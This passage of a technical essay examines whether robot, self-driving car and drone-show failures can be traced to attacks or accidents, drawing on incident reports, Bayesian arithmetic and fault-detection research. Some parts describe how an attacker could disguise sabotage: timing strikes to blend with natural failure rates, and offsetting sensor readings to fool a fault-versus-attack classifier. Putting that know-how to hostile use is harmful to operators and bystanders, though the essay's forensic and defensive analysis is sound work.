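Pulling over was a safety function, meant to bring the car into what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term means only that the car has come to a stable stop. Remote operators connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and found it already pulling over. The woman's lower legs were in view of the left side camera the whole time. The taxi might have dragged her for up to 30 metres if the wheel speeds had not disagreed. The software reacted because the car was not moving properly, and did not identify anyone underneath.

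Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman therefore uses the term "functional insufficiencies", meaning that parts can work as designed while the design does not cover the situation. Under the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues, both these gaps and the wrong label in the map are still human-made, non-malicious faults.

An intruder with access to the map could have planted the same label, but nothing suggests that anyone did. Exponent inspected the car, studied its recordings, design documents and maintenance records, and relied on Cruise for its data. Its summary lists no check for tampering, and there was little reason to make one because the recordings already fitted an accidental explanation.

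The maintenance records also contain a routine entry that a more suspicious investigator could have mistaken for evidence of an attack. On the morning of the accident, the car had signaled that its right front camera needed recalibration. Technicians cleaned the sensors, ran calibration tests and closed the job about ten hours before the collision. Such an entry might be an important clue after an attack on calibration values, like the one Quarta and colleagues prepared for the factory arm.

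### Lost footing: balance controllers

Walking robots can fail at the control step in a way that wheeled ones cannot. Featherstone (2021) distinguishes robots with a broad base, which are stable as long as the push of the ground stays within the area their feet outline, from robots on narrow feet, which have to balance actively. Active balancing depends on knowing which feet are on the ground. According to *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*, from the humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics, the physics of a leg are different when it swings and when it is planted. To keep the calculation manageable, engineers commonly assume that the feet stay planted while the robot reaches with its arms.

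State estimation often uses a similar assumption. A walking robot can work out its own speed from its joints if it takes the standing foot to be motionless: when the foot moves backwards relative to the body at half a metre per second, the body must be moving forwards at half a metre per second. If the foot in fact has a velocity $v_{\text{foot}}$ of its own, the estimate becomes

$$\hat{v}_{\text{body}} = v_{\text{body}} - v_{\text{foot}}$$

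A foot that slides backwards at 0.3 metres per second makes the robot's estimated speed 0.3 metres per second too high. After a fifth of a second, the estimated position is also off by 6 centimetres. The controller may then slow down or shift weight to correct a movement that did not happen.

*TACOS* (2026), a paper on choosing footholds, points out that soft or shifting ground also violates the assumption. *Proprioceptive State Estimation for Quadruped Robots using Invariant Kalman Filtering* (2024) lists drift from wrong contact estimates among the main challenges for robots that navigate without cameras or LiDAR.

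Newer estimators therefore try to detect bad contacts and give them less weight. *Attention-Based Neural-Augmented Kalman Filter for Legged Robot State Estimation* (2026) uses a contact detector with a reported accuracy of about 97 per cent. If such a detector labels each foot 500 times a second, it makes an average of about 15 errors per foot every second. Most of these errors must be harmless, since the robots can still walk, but a run of them at the wrong moment can register in the controller as a sudden shove.

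The assumption fails completely when a robot hangs from a rope with its feet in the air. Suppose it hangs at a constant lean $x$, and its controller adds a correction $c\,x$ to the motor torque in every round until the lean is gone. On the ground, the torque would push the body upright. In the air the legs have nothing to push against, so the lean remains, and after $n$ rounds the torque has reached

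$$u_n = u_0 + n\,c\,x$$

If $c$ is 0.1 newton metres per degree and the controller runs 500 rounds per second, a lean of 5 degrees adds 250 newton metres within a second, easily enough to fling a leg about. The swinging legs then shake the body, and the controller reacts to that as well. A learned controller may not contain an explicit sum like this, but if its training never included hanging in the air, there is no reason to expect sensible commands from it.

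Videos from 2025 of suspended Unitree robots thrashing about look like this failure, but none comes with a reliable account of the cause. In July Cix Liv, of the robot-fighting company REK, posted a clip of a robot bringing down the crane it hangs from. Liv explained that the team had run "a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". The explanation fits the mechanism, but it is one sentence from the robot's operator, and Futurism could not tell whether the clip was a publicity stunt. Sources also disagree about the model, which Futurism took for a G1 and VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* calls an H1, a larger humanoid. New Atlas could only suggest that a tether at the head had upset the balance of an H1 in a similar clip from May.

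### Missing safeguards

In many factory accidents, the robot does what it should, and the failure is something people left undone. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) collected 42 public records of robot accidents as source material for testing a method of assigning responsibility. Most come from the United States, including workplace accident narratives from 1984 to 2024.

| What went wrong | Records |
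|---|---|
| A single wrong command | 11 |
| A missing safeguard, such as an absent supervisor or power that nobody had locked off | 11 |
| Unexpected start-up during maintenance | 7 |
| A command overtaken by other events, or a defeated protection | 6 |
| Several failures that did harm only in combination | 6 |
| An error passed down a chain of command | 1 |

Unexpected start-up was also the most common pattern in an analysis of 41 deaths involving robots in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Typically, a worker enters the robot's cell to repair something, and nobody has stopped the robot first. The robot then carries out a valid command and hits the worker. An engineer who examined only its sensors and software would find nothing wrong.

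The counts describe the collection better than they describe robot accidents in general. Du and Chen wanted examples of different causal patterns, not a representative sample, and some of their 42 entries are studies or classifications of accidents rather than single accidents. Their search for the word "robot" in workplace records would also miss most drones and self-driving cars.

An older and much larger collection covers surgical robots. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, published in 2016 by Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, examines 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration received between 2000 and 2013. About three quarters concerned device malfunctions, 1,391 patient injuries and 144 deaths. A report links an event to a robot but does not prove that the robot caused it, since the operation itself can also harm patients.

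### How many attacks the records could hide

None of the six categories in the table is for attacks. An attack that nobody recognised would be recorded as something else, so the records are not evidence that attacks on robots almost never injure anyone.

If an intruder injured a worker using the false display that Quarta and colleagues demonstrated, the accident would probably be recorded as "unexpected start-up during maintenance". Similarly, the ATSB classed 94 of the 1,165 drone occurrences reported to it from 2017 to 2020 as data-link occurrences, which it defines as a partial or complete loss of digital transmission or reception. The definition does not specify a cause, so it covers both a jammed link and a broken antenna.

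A short calculation shows how much depends on whether investigators would have noticed. Let $a$ be the share of accidents that involve an attack, and $d$ the chance that an investigation recognises an attack when there was one. If 42 investigations recognise none, then values of $a$ and $d$ that would make such a result less than 5 per cent likely can be ruled out with some confidence:

$$(1 - a\,d)^{42} \ge 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a\,d \le 0.069$$

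If investigators always recognise attacks, at most about 7 per cent of accidents involve one. If they recognise only one in ten, the limit rises to 69 per cent, which is too high to be useful. The calculation treats the 42 records as a random sample of separate accidents, which is a generous assumption. It gives only an upper limit, and the true share may well be close to zero.

Nobody seems to have measured $d$ for robots, but there are good reasons to think it is low. Safety investigators mostly look for something they can fix. By law the ATSB does not investigate for the purpose of criminal action, and Exponent's task was to explain the taxi's behaviour. Many other events get no real investigation. For example, when humanoid robots crashed into barriers and thrashed about before two robotics events in Beijing, the AI-written summary in OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During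 Beijing Robotics Events* (2026), an entry in a public AI incident database, attributed this to "technical failures".

An early guess at the cause can also bias the rest of the investigation. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system for finding the causes of software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. In early trials, a single AI analyst tended to adopt whatever cause the person reporting the problem had suggested, or to settle on the first plausible one. The system therefore uses several analysts and shows the reporter's theory to only one of them. On 12 past incidents, it located the faulty file in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single analyst.

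People found the explanations hard to judge even when they knew how the fault had been repaired. One expert accepted an explanation from the system's top three in 9 of the 12 cases, the other in only 4. All of these incidents were ordinary software failures. An attack that exploits a bug would be even harder to recognise, because the search for a cause could easily stop once the bug was found.

Even so, many of the recorded accidents probably didn't involve an attacker. When a worker has skipped the lockout and a robot has carried out its normal program, those two facts are enough to explain the accident. Many of the older factory robots also had no outside network connection, so an intruder had few ways in. This makes attacks less likely in the old records, but for the same reason those records are a poor guide to robots like the G1, which anyone within Bluetooth range could take over.

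## Why the physical outcome cannot settle the cause

Drone light shows allow an unusually close comparison between attacks and malfunctions. Similar drones have come down in similar ways in front of large crowds, and the explanations include jamming by a rival company and wind.

In a typical show, hundreds of small drones carry coloured lights along pre-programmed paths. At a 2023 show in Melbourne, the minimum distance between drones was about 1.5 metres, and they had no sensors for avoiding one another. Uncorrected satellite positions can be several metres off, so a fixed receiver on the ground sends the drones corrections that reduce the error to centimetres. A disturbance that would hardly matter to a single camera drone can therefore disrupt a show.

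### Hong Kong, 2018: jamming by persons unknown

On 27 October 2018, 100 drones took off over Victoria Harbour during Hong Kong's Wine & Dine Festival. The swarm began to break up within minutes, and 46 drones came down slowly, most of them into the water. Nobody was hurt. The show had gone well on the two previous evenings.

*Hong Kong Drone Light Show Goes Wrong* (Smith, 2018) reports that the city's tourism board first suspected hackers of corrupting the program on the computer that coordinates the drones. The police investigated overnight and ruled this out. The board then announced that someone had jammed the GPS signal, according to the South China Morning Post's *Drone display at Hong Kong Wine & Dine Festival cancelled*.

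By Monday the board's chairman was speaking of a "culprit". That day officials also raided two radio dealers suspected of selling illegal jammers. The South China Morning Post's *HK$1 million in damage caused by GPS jamming* notes that the raid followed regular market checks, though it could easily look like a breakthrough in the case.

Several people had doubts. Anthony Lai, a computer security researcher, suggested that drones on the same channel might have interfered with one another, and asked why a deliberate jammer would have affected only some of them. Rex Ngan, the founder of a local drone association, thought someone had probably pointed a powerful device at the drones from the shore. But he also said that tall buildings often disturb GPS in Hong Kong, and Unmanned Airspace reports him saying that even mobile phone networks could be to blame.

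Lai's question has a possible answer. In open air, the power $P$ that a drone receives from a jammer falls with the square of the distance $r$:

$$P \propto \frac{1}{r^2}$$

A drone 200 metres from the jammer receives a quarter of the power that reaches one at 100 metres. If the GPS receivers fail somewhere between those two levels, the near part of the swarm comes down and the far part flies on. A weak GPS signal in one corner of the harbour would also split the swarm, so a partial failure is poor evidence for or against jamming. In Xi'an, also in 2018, 496 of 1,374 drones went wrong in a record attempt by the Chinese manufacturer Ehang. There the partial failure counted as a sign of an attack, and the company alleged "targeted jamming", according to CGTN's *Why Ehang's record-breaking 1,374-drone show became a disaster?*

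The Hong Kong police opened a criminal investigation. SkyMagic, which flew the drones, promised more information once the investigation was over, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Dozens of Drones Crash after GPS Jammed Causing HK$1M in Damages*. No arrest, final police finding or account from SkyMagic appears to be public. The case for jamming therefore rests on an early police conclusion that the public knows only through the organisers.

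### Melbourne, 2023: wind

On 14 July 2023, 500 drones took off from a wharf in Melbourne before a football match, and cameras around the harbour filmed them colliding and falling. The control computer lost contact with almost 400 of them within 20 seconds, and 427 ended up in the water.

A spectator could easily have mistaken this for jamming. The two pilots saw the position errors pile up on their screen but did not connect them with the wind. The site's history was also misleading, because magnetic interference, probably from steel in the old dock's concrete, had affected an earlier show there.

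The final report, the ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, appeared in July 2025 and rejects three hostile explanations:

- **Interference with the satellite signal.** The crew's spectrum analyser, which displays radio signals by frequency, had shown nothing abnormal before the show. Eight minutes before launch, every drone had a high-accuracy position from at least 23 satellites.
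- **Spoofing.** The positions on the control computer's map matched the camera footage. Spoofing would have made the map and the footage disagree.
- **Hostile takeover.** The computer showed no command or change of flight mode that the pilot or the drones' own logic could not account for. Drones that an intruder had sent elsewhere would probably also have reported that they were on target, whereas these reported that they were out of position.

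The evidence for wind is more direct. The manufacturer, Damoda, sets a wind limit of 8 metres per second for these drones. The control computer showed 9.9 shortly after launch and 18.5 once the swarm had moved out over the water. Wind force grows roughly with the square of wind speed, so the force at the peak was more than five times the force at the limit.

The flight logs showed motors at full throttle and drones that leaned by up to 53 degrees to hold their position. A drone of weight $mg$ that leans at an angle $\theta$ needs a thrust of

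$$T = \frac{mg}{\cos\theta}$$

to stay at the same height. At 53 degrees, that is 1.66 times its weight. The motors could not deliver enough, so drones that the pilot had ordered to hover in place slowly sank into the harbour.

The software calculates the wind speed shown on the screen from the drones' lean, their motor speeds and the gap between their planned and actual positions, not from a wind gauge. A fault or an attack that produced similar readings in still air might therefore also have appeared as wind, which makes independent evidence valuable. An airport about 11 kilometres away recorded gusts of 13 to 15 metres per second, and a harbour camera showed flags at full stretch during the launch.

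The records have other gaps. Another window covered the map once the swarm set off for the show area, so the map could not be compared with the footage after that. The flight logs came only from drones that had stayed out of the water. These gaps are unlikely to conceal an attack, because dozens of drones were already out of position while the map was still visible.

### Two shows that lost their positions

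SkyMagic also operated the Sydney show on 25 May 2026, when 89 of about 1,000 drones came down during the Vivid festival. *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* (Cove, 2026) reports that 83 fell into the harbour and six landed on boardwalks and a bridge. *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour* (Nelson, 2026) quotes a witness who described "cascading failures" and drones that hit the marina within metres of people.

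The company blamed "an unforeseen change in the radio frequency environment" (DroneXL, 2026). The change had made the drones' positions less accurate, and some drones had responded with a failsafe landing. Man of Many reports that a day after the accident Karen Jones, head of the state's tourism agency, said there had been no deliberate interference. Days later, SkyMagic was still investigating what it called outside interference, a phrase that could describe either a neighbour's faulty transmitter or a jammer.

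The ATSB (2026) investigation covers interviews, video and data the drones sent back. The agency planned to finish in the last quarter of 2026 and does not seem to have published a report by early December. It lists the accident partly as a data-link occurrence, a category that does not specify the cause.

SkyMagic's drones landed on water in both Hong Kong and Sydney after positioning problems. Within days, officials had blamed sabotage in Hong Kong and ruled it out in Sydney. No recording of the interfering signal appears to be public in either case, so outsiders cannot check either conclusion.

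Hong Kong also had a failure with an apparently natural cause. Organisers cancelled drone shows on 30 September and 1 October 2024 because the drones could not get good satellite positions. Au and Lo report in *Hong Kong lawmakers call for contingency plans for drone shows* that on the first evening the organiser first cited a technical issue, then blamed the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. Solar activity can disturb this layer and make satellite signals flicker, an effect called ionospheric scintillation.

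In *LCQ10*, a written reply to a legislator, the Hong Kong Government said that human factors had not been involved. It explained that the operators had tested and rehearsed repeatedly, including on the day, and that the disturbance had come on suddenly. The city's communications regulator generally monitors the radio spectrum at government shows to detect harmful transmitters. This makes the natural explanation credible, although the reply contains no measurements from either evening. Measurements inside a satellite receiver can also help separate jamming from natural disturbances.

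### When somebody finds a jammer

In Chengdu in May 2020, more than a dozen drones crashed during a holiday show. According to DroneDJ (2021), the police found that employees of a rival company had used jammers because the organisers had rejected their bid. The crash looked much like the others, and the investigators settled the case by identifying the people responsible and their motive.

The reported cause of a drone show failure in Zhengzhou in 2021 changed more than once. About 200 drones were performing when dozens of them plunged towards a crowd of thousands, though nobody was hurt. The organisers first accused a competitor of sabotage, then told the police that their own "operation errors" might be to blame, according to The China Project's *Drones fall from the sky during failed performance in Zhengzhou* (2021). A month later, a postscript to the RNT Foundation's *Huge Drone Display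 Falls From Sky* (2021) reported a claim by the head of GPSPatron, a company that monitors satellite signals, that Chinese authorities had confirmed a spoofing attack by a rival. That may be true, but it is a second-hand account of a finding that the authorities do not seem to have published.

In July 2024, 55 of 200 drones came down in a lake in SeaTac, Washington, after some of them lost their GPS signal. The operator's chief executive argued that nothing was wrong with the drones or the software, so the cause had to be outside interference. *Drone Show Fail* (McNabb, 2024) reports that he named two possibilities, mobile phone towers on the wrong frequency and an illegal jammer. Even if his argument is right, it rules out only the operator's own equipment, which the operator has an obvious interest in doing. The US aviation regulator opened an investigation.

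In December 2024, authorities in Quanzhou, China, seem to have brought down the drones in a show while jamming a camera drone that someone had flown into the area without telling them, according to the RNT Foundation's *Massive drone show destroyed by jamming* (2024). The jamming was deliberate but not aimed at the show, so this counts as an ordinary safety failure, like the crash caused by the van driver's jammer.

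### How a failsafe hides the cause

A failsafe reacts to a symptom. When a drone's position estimate becomes too inaccurate, the drone lands without first identifying the cause. This is sensible because a diagnosis would take time the drone may not have. It also means that many different causes lead to the same few movements.

The table lists four such drone rules from this section and the previous one. The causes in the last two columns are illustrations, not findings about particular accidents.

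| What the drone detects | What it does | Possible ordinary cause | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its position is too inaccurate (SkyMagic) | Lands | Disturbed ionosphere | Jammed satellite signal |
| It has left the permitted area (Damoda) | Turns back, and shuts off its motors if it stays outside | Strong wind | Spoofed position |
| Its battery is low (Damoda) | Returns to the launch point | Worn battery | Commands that waste power |
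| The control signal has been missing for more than three seconds (DJI Inspire 2) | Returns to the take-off point | Broken antenna | Jammed control link |

In terms of probability, let $O$ be the movement that people see and $T$ the symptom that triggers the failsafe. If the failsafe responds only to $T$, then

$$P(O \mid T, \text{attack}) = P(O \mid T, \text{no attack})$$

Once investigators know that the failsafe triggered, they can learn nothing more from the landing about whether there was an attack. Any evidence is in what happened before the trigger.

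Real failures are more varied than this, but the variety does not always help identify the cause. In Melbourne, wind made drones fail in several different ways. Some lost altitude because their motors were too weak for the wind, others collided, and some switched to a landing mode after an autopilot error. At least 11 left the permitted area, where the motors shut off if a drone does not get back inside. The copilot switched off one that was flying away. Almost all of them ended up in the harbour.

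The landing can also destroy evidence. Operators like to fly over water because it keeps the public away, and DroneXL credits SkyMagic with a failsafe that put most of the Sydney drones into the harbour rather than into people. But when a drone sinks, its flight log may be lost. Divers in Melbourne never found 191 of the 427 lost drones.

### What the fall adds to the odds

Bayes' rule states how much a piece of evidence should change an investigator's mind. In its odds form, for an attack $A$, no attack $N$ and evidence $E$, it reads

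$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid N)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, which are the odds of an attack given the evidence. They equal the prior odds, from before the evidence, times the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of an attack, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. If the evidence is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

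The following example uses invented inputs to show the size of these effects. An attack here means that somebody set out to bring down the drone show. Everything else counts as no attack, including wind, scintillation and jamming for another purpose.

Suppose that 2 per cent of failed drone shows involve an attack. In this failure, drones descended into the water, as their failsafe would have made them do after either an attack or a malfunction. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the probability of an attack stays at 2 per cent.

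Now suppose that a monitoring station recorded a jamming signal during the show. Such a recording turns up in 90 per cent of attacks and 2 per cent of other failures, a ratio of 45:

$$\frac{1}{49} \times \frac{0.9}{0.02} = \frac{45}{49} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(A \mid E) = \frac{45}{45+49} \approx 48\%$$

Investigators then trace the signal to an unlicensed transmitter. Among failures with a recorded jamming signal, such a trace is eight times as likely if there was an attack as if there was not. The odds of an attack therefore rise to 360 to 49, a probability of about 88 per cent.

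Suppose 100 of 5,000 failed shows involve an attack. A jamming signal is on record in 90 of the attacks and in 98 of the other 4,900 failures, so slightly less than half of the failures with a recorded signal are attacks. If the signal is traced to an unlicensed transmitter in 80 per cent of those 90 attacks and 10 per cent of those 98 other failures, then 72 attacks and about 10 other failures have both a recorded signal and a trace to an unlicensed transmitter.

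Even this evidence does not prove intent. In each of those last 10 cases, an unlicensed transmitter was jamming near the show, but its owner was not trying to bring the drones down. Investigators cannot learn the owner's purpose from more radio measurements, so they need evidence about the owner.

The result depends heavily on the prior:

| Share of failures that are attacks | After the fall | After the jamming signal | After the trace |
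|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 4% | 26% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 18% | 64% |
| 1 in 50 | 2% | 48% | 88% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 83% | 98% |

Two investigators can therefore agree on all the evidence and still reach different verdicts, if they start from different prior probabilities of an attack. Nobody has good data on this prior for drone shows, and it surely varies between them. It should be higher for a show whose organisers have just turned down an angry competitor, as in Chengdu, than for a show without known enemies.

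The assumption that jamming signals appear in 2 per cent of other failures matters just as much, and that figure may be too low. Drone shows are sensitive to all kinds of radio interference, so transmitters not aimed at the show could cause a sizeable share of ordinary failures. If a signal that looks like jamming appears in 20 per cent of them, the ratio drops from 45 to 4.5. With the original prior of 1 in 50, the recording then raises the probability of an attack to only 8 per cent, and the trace raises it to 42 per cent.

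A monitoring station that was running and recorded nothing also provides evidence. The ratio is then 0.1 to 0.98, and the probability of an attack falls from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. This holds only for attacks that the station could have detected. If nobody was monitoring, the estimate stays at 2 per cent.

Investigators can easily count the same evidence twice. In the example, the trace is possible only because a station had recorded the signal, and the two findings together have a ratio of 45 times 8, or 360. An investigator who takes 360 as the ratio for the trace alone and then multiplies it by 45 again reaches 99.7 per cent without any new evidence.

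It is also easy to count the failure twice when using the prior. Falling drones do make an attack more likely, but the prior of 1 in 50 already accounts for this. Suppose that the 5,000 failures come from 500,000 shows and that all 100 attacks succeed. Before anyone knows how a show went, the odds of an attack are 1 to 4,999. Learning that it failed raises them to 1 to 49, which is the prior of 1 in 50. The outcome can separate failed shows from successful ones, but it does not further help separate attacks from other failures.

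### Outcomes that do carry some information

A likelihood ratio of exactly 1 is a simplification, because some failures fit one explanation better than another. The RNT Foundation, for example, argued that jammed drones should land automatically, whereas many in the Zhengzhou video came down far too fast. This is a fair point against simple jamming, but it leaves several other explanations. On drones like those in Melbourne, the motors could shut off because of a false position outside the permitted area, or because a gust really blew the drone out of it. A programming error might also send drones into the ground at speed.

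Repetition looks more suspicious than it often is. Suppose a delivery drone visits 20 addresses equally often and fails three times, always at the same one. If failures struck at random, the chance of this would be 1 in 400, since the second and third failures would each have a 1 in 20 chance of matching the first. But some ordinary causes stay in one place, such as a steel roof that disturbs the compass. If 30 per cent of repeated ordinary failures have such a local cause, and an attacker would stick to one address 90 per cent of the time, the ratio is

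$$\frac{0.9}{0.3 + 0.7 \times \frac{1}{400}} \approx 3$$

With a prior of 1 in 50, the probability of an attack rises to about 6 per cent. These inputs are invented too, but the large gap between 400 and 3 does not depend on their exact values. The pattern is strong evidence against pure chance but only weak evidence of an attack. Hong Kong's two cancelled shows in 2024 were on consecutive evenings, and the government attributed both failures to the ionosphere.

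The timing of failures and which robots they affect are more informative about the cause when they follow something that matters only to people, such as ownership. If two companies fly the same model of drone at the same site and only one company's drones keep failing, wind and solar activity are poor explanations, because neither depends on who owns a drone. The failures may still share an ordinary cause, such as that company's software settings or maintenance contractor. Failures that begin the day after a company wins a disputed contract raise similar suspicions, but new contracts also bring new routes, new staff and heavier workloads.

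An adversary who knows what investigators look for can avoid these patterns. Suppose that 1 in 10 of a fleet's ordinary failures happens while customers are visiting, and that an attacker wants to embarrass the company in front of them. If the attacker strikes only during visits, each incident has a likelihood ratio of 10, and two incidents already give 100. If the attacker instead strikes during visits 2 times in 10, an incident during a visit has a ratio of only 2, and any other incident has a ratio of 8/9, which speaks slightly against an attack. The average gain per incident, measured in logarithms so that the ratios add up, is

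$$0.2 \ln 2 + 0.8 \ln \frac{8}{9} \approx 0.044$$

The evidence from timing takes about 90 incidents to reach a combined factor of 50. If the attacker exactly matches the natural rate of 1 in 10, the ratio is 1 for every incident, so timing never helps distinguish an attack from a malfunction.

With this disguise, most of the attacker's strikes fall at moments that do not matter. Someone who needs a particular show to fail on a particular evening cannot spread the attacks out, but a single incident gives investigators little evidence. If the likelihood ratio is 10 and the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 50, the incident raises that probability to only 17 per cent. The attacker can lower it further by waiting for a windy evening, when the drones might have come down anyway.

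## What motion and sensor signals can reveal

Recordings from a robot's sensors and motors reveal more about a failure than the robot's final movement does, because they show how the failure developed. They usually show that something went wrong, and often where in the control loop it began. It is harder to tell from them whether someone caused the failure on purpose, especially if the attacker knows the robot well.

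### Residuals and alarms

Most methods start from a residual, the difference between a sensor's measurement $y_k$ and the value $\hat{y}_k$ that a model of the robot predicts:

$$r_k = y_k - \hat{y}_k$$

Suppose a delivery robot is 10 metres along a corridor and drives at 1 metre per second. The model predicts that it will be at 10.1 metres a tenth of a second later. If the sensor then reads 10.12 metres, the residual is 2 centimetres, which may be ordinary noise. A reading of 10.5 metres would leave a residual of 40 centimetres, which needs an explanation.

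Even healthy sensors are noisy, so engineers must choose a threshold for the alarm. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres and the threshold is 6 centimetres, about 0.27 per cent of healthy readings cross it. At ten readings a second, that is a false alarm roughly every 37 seconds. Many detectors therefore average the squared residuals over a longer window, which reduces false alarms but delays real alarms.

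The prediction also has to use data from something other than the suspect sensor. The line-following robot that settled 20 centimetres to one side measured a distance of zero. A model using its earlier readings would have predicted the same, so the residual was zero too. A second sensor would reveal the error but not its cause. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, give the example of a car whose GPS and odometer give different speeds, which could mean that either one is faulty or under attack.

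Research on attack detection often ignores this ambiguity. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) tested a detector that chooses between several descriptions of a robot's condition, such as "under no sensor attack" and "under LiDAR sensor attack". It recognised a jammed wheel after 0.76 seconds and a blocked LiDAR after 0.55 seconds, with error rates of about 3 per cent or less. But a stone can jam a wheel and a plastic bag can block a LiDAR, and the detector has no description for such accidents. If it raises an alarm for 97 per cent of jammed wheels regardless of the cause, that alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1 between attack and accident.

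*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) presents a method that identifies which of a vehicle's sensors an attacker has targeted. The method then reconstructs the missing values from records made before the attack so that the vehicle can keep operating. Knowing which sensor went wrong helps with recovery, but it doesn't show whether an attack or an ordinary malfunction was the cause.

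*Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020) states that most methods for detecting sensor attacks in industrial control systems cannot distinguish an attack from a faulty measurement. It discusses one method that tries to, by modeling each sensor's short-lived faults, such as GPS errors in a tunnel. That method cannot handle permanent failures, such as a cut wire, and does not account for an attacker who imitates a short-lived fault.

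Inspecting the hardware can help because, as Barbeau, Carle and colleagues (2019) note in *Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, the component that seems faulty in an attack may be sound. A cracked sensor therefore suggests a fault. A sensor that works on the test bench is weaker evidence for an attack, because loose contacts and passing interference often disappear on the bench too.

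### Telling attacks from faults by direction

Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, set out to separate the two causes mathematically. They start from the idea that false commands and physical faults may push a machine's state in different directions. Their model of the machine is

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu + \eta$$

Here $x$ is the state, $A$ describes how it changes by itself, $B$ describes how the commands $u$ act on it, and $\eta$ is an unknown disturbance. An attacker who adds $\alpha$ to the commands causes $\eta = B\alpha$, because false commands act through the same motors as genuine ones. A fault of size $f$ causes $\eta = Ef$, where $E$ describes how this type of fault acts on the state. Engineers have to work out $E$ in advance by analysing how the machine's parts can fail.

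Running a copy of the model alongside the machine gives an estimate of the disturbance $\eta$. A strong correction continually pushes the copy towards the measured state. Once the copy follows that state closely, the average correction equals $\eta$.

Roy and Dey then compare two distances. The range of $B$ is the set of all disturbances that false commands can produce, and the range of $E$ is the set of all disturbances that the fault can produce. The metric $M$ is the distance of $\eta$ from the range of $B$ minus its distance from the range of $E$:

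$$M(\eta) = \lVert \eta - P_B\,\eta \rVert - \lVert \eta - P_E\,\eta \rVert, \qquad P_B = B(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top$$

$P_B\,\eta$ and $P_E\,\eta$ are the points closest to $\eta$ in the ranges of $B$ and $E$, respectively. The disturbance fits an attack better if $M$ is negative and a fault better if $M$ is positive.

In their example, $B = (3, 2)$ and $E = (2, 5)$, so each range is a straight line through the origin. The disturbance $(2, 5)$ lies on the fault line, and its distance from the attack line is

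$$\frac{|3 \times 5 - 2 \times 2|}{\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2}} = \frac{11}{\sqrt{13}} \approx 3.05$$

$M$ is therefore +3.05, which indicates a fault. The disturbance $(3, 2)$ lies on the attack line and is $11/\sqrt{29} \approx 2.04$ away from the fault line, so $M$ is −2.04, which indicates an attack. Doubling a disturbance doubles $M$, so the size of $M$ does not measure certainty.

Roy and Dey tested the method in two simulations, one of a slowly growing fault and one of an attack that drove the state to chosen values. $M$ had the correct sign in both once the estimate settled. In the fault simulation this took about 0.2 seconds, during which $M$ was zero or negative. The simulations did not model any particular robot, and the equations have no separate term for sensor noise.

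### Where the directions overlap

The method fails for faults in the actuators. A worn motor that delivers 20 per cent less than the controller commands causes the disturbance $B(-0.2\,u)$, and so does an attacker who reduces every command by 20 per cent. $E$ then equals $B$, so the two distances are always equal and $M$ is zero.

If the machine has enough independent actuators for $B$ to span every direction, false commands can imitate any fault. The distance from the range of $B$ is then always zero, so $M$ is never positive and the method never outputs "fault".

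A robot arm with a motor at every joint comes close to this case. Friction, a worn bearing and a collision all apply torque to a joint, and so does its motor, so false commands can imitate any of them up to the motor's maximum torque. Attacks may be easier to distinguish from faults on drones, because ordinary rotors push only along their own axis. If a drone lurches sideways without tilting first, altered rotor commands are unlikely to be the cause.

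Roy and Dey also state that an attack is indistinguishable from the fault $f$ if the attacker chooses $\alpha = B^{\dagger}Ef$, where $B^{\dagger}$ is the generalized inverse of $B$. This choice gives the closest imitation that false commands can achieve, but it is exact only if $Ef$ lies in the range of $B$, a condition they do not state. Their own example does not meet this condition. For a fault of size 1, the formula gives $\alpha = 16/13$ and a disturbance of about $(3.69, 2.46)$, whereas the fault would have caused $(2, 5)$. $M$ is then about −2.51, so the method still recognises the attack.

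The method also assumes that the sensors measure the whole state, that nobody has tampered with them, and that a fault and an attack never occur together. Applying the formula to a few other disturbances shows what can happen when these assumptions don't hold.

| True cause | Disturbance | Distance from attack line | Distance from fault line | $M$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | (2, 5) | 0 + 3.05 | 0 | +3.05 | Fault |
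| Attack | (3, 2) | 0 | 2.04 | −2.04 | Attack |
| Attack that imitates the fault | (3.69, 2.46) | 0 | 2.51 | −2.51 | Attack |
| Fault and attack together | (5, 7) | 3.05 | 2.04 | +1.01 | Fault |
| Gust of wind | (1, 0) | 0.55 | 0.93 | −0.37 | Attack |

When a fault and an attack coincide, the fault can hide the attack. The method also wrongly classifies the gust as an attack, because it has to choose between fault and attack and the gust is neither.

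Tampering with the sensors is the most serious problem. If an attacker adds a constant offset $a$ to the readings, the estimated disturbance settles at $\eta - Aa$. In the simulated machine, $A$ is diagonal with entries −30 and −20. Offsets of only −0.056 and 0.127 therefore make the imperfect imitation $(3.69, 2.46)$ appear as $(2, 5)$ and raise $M$ from −2.51 to +3.05. An attacker who can alter both commands and readings can thus get whichever verdict they want.

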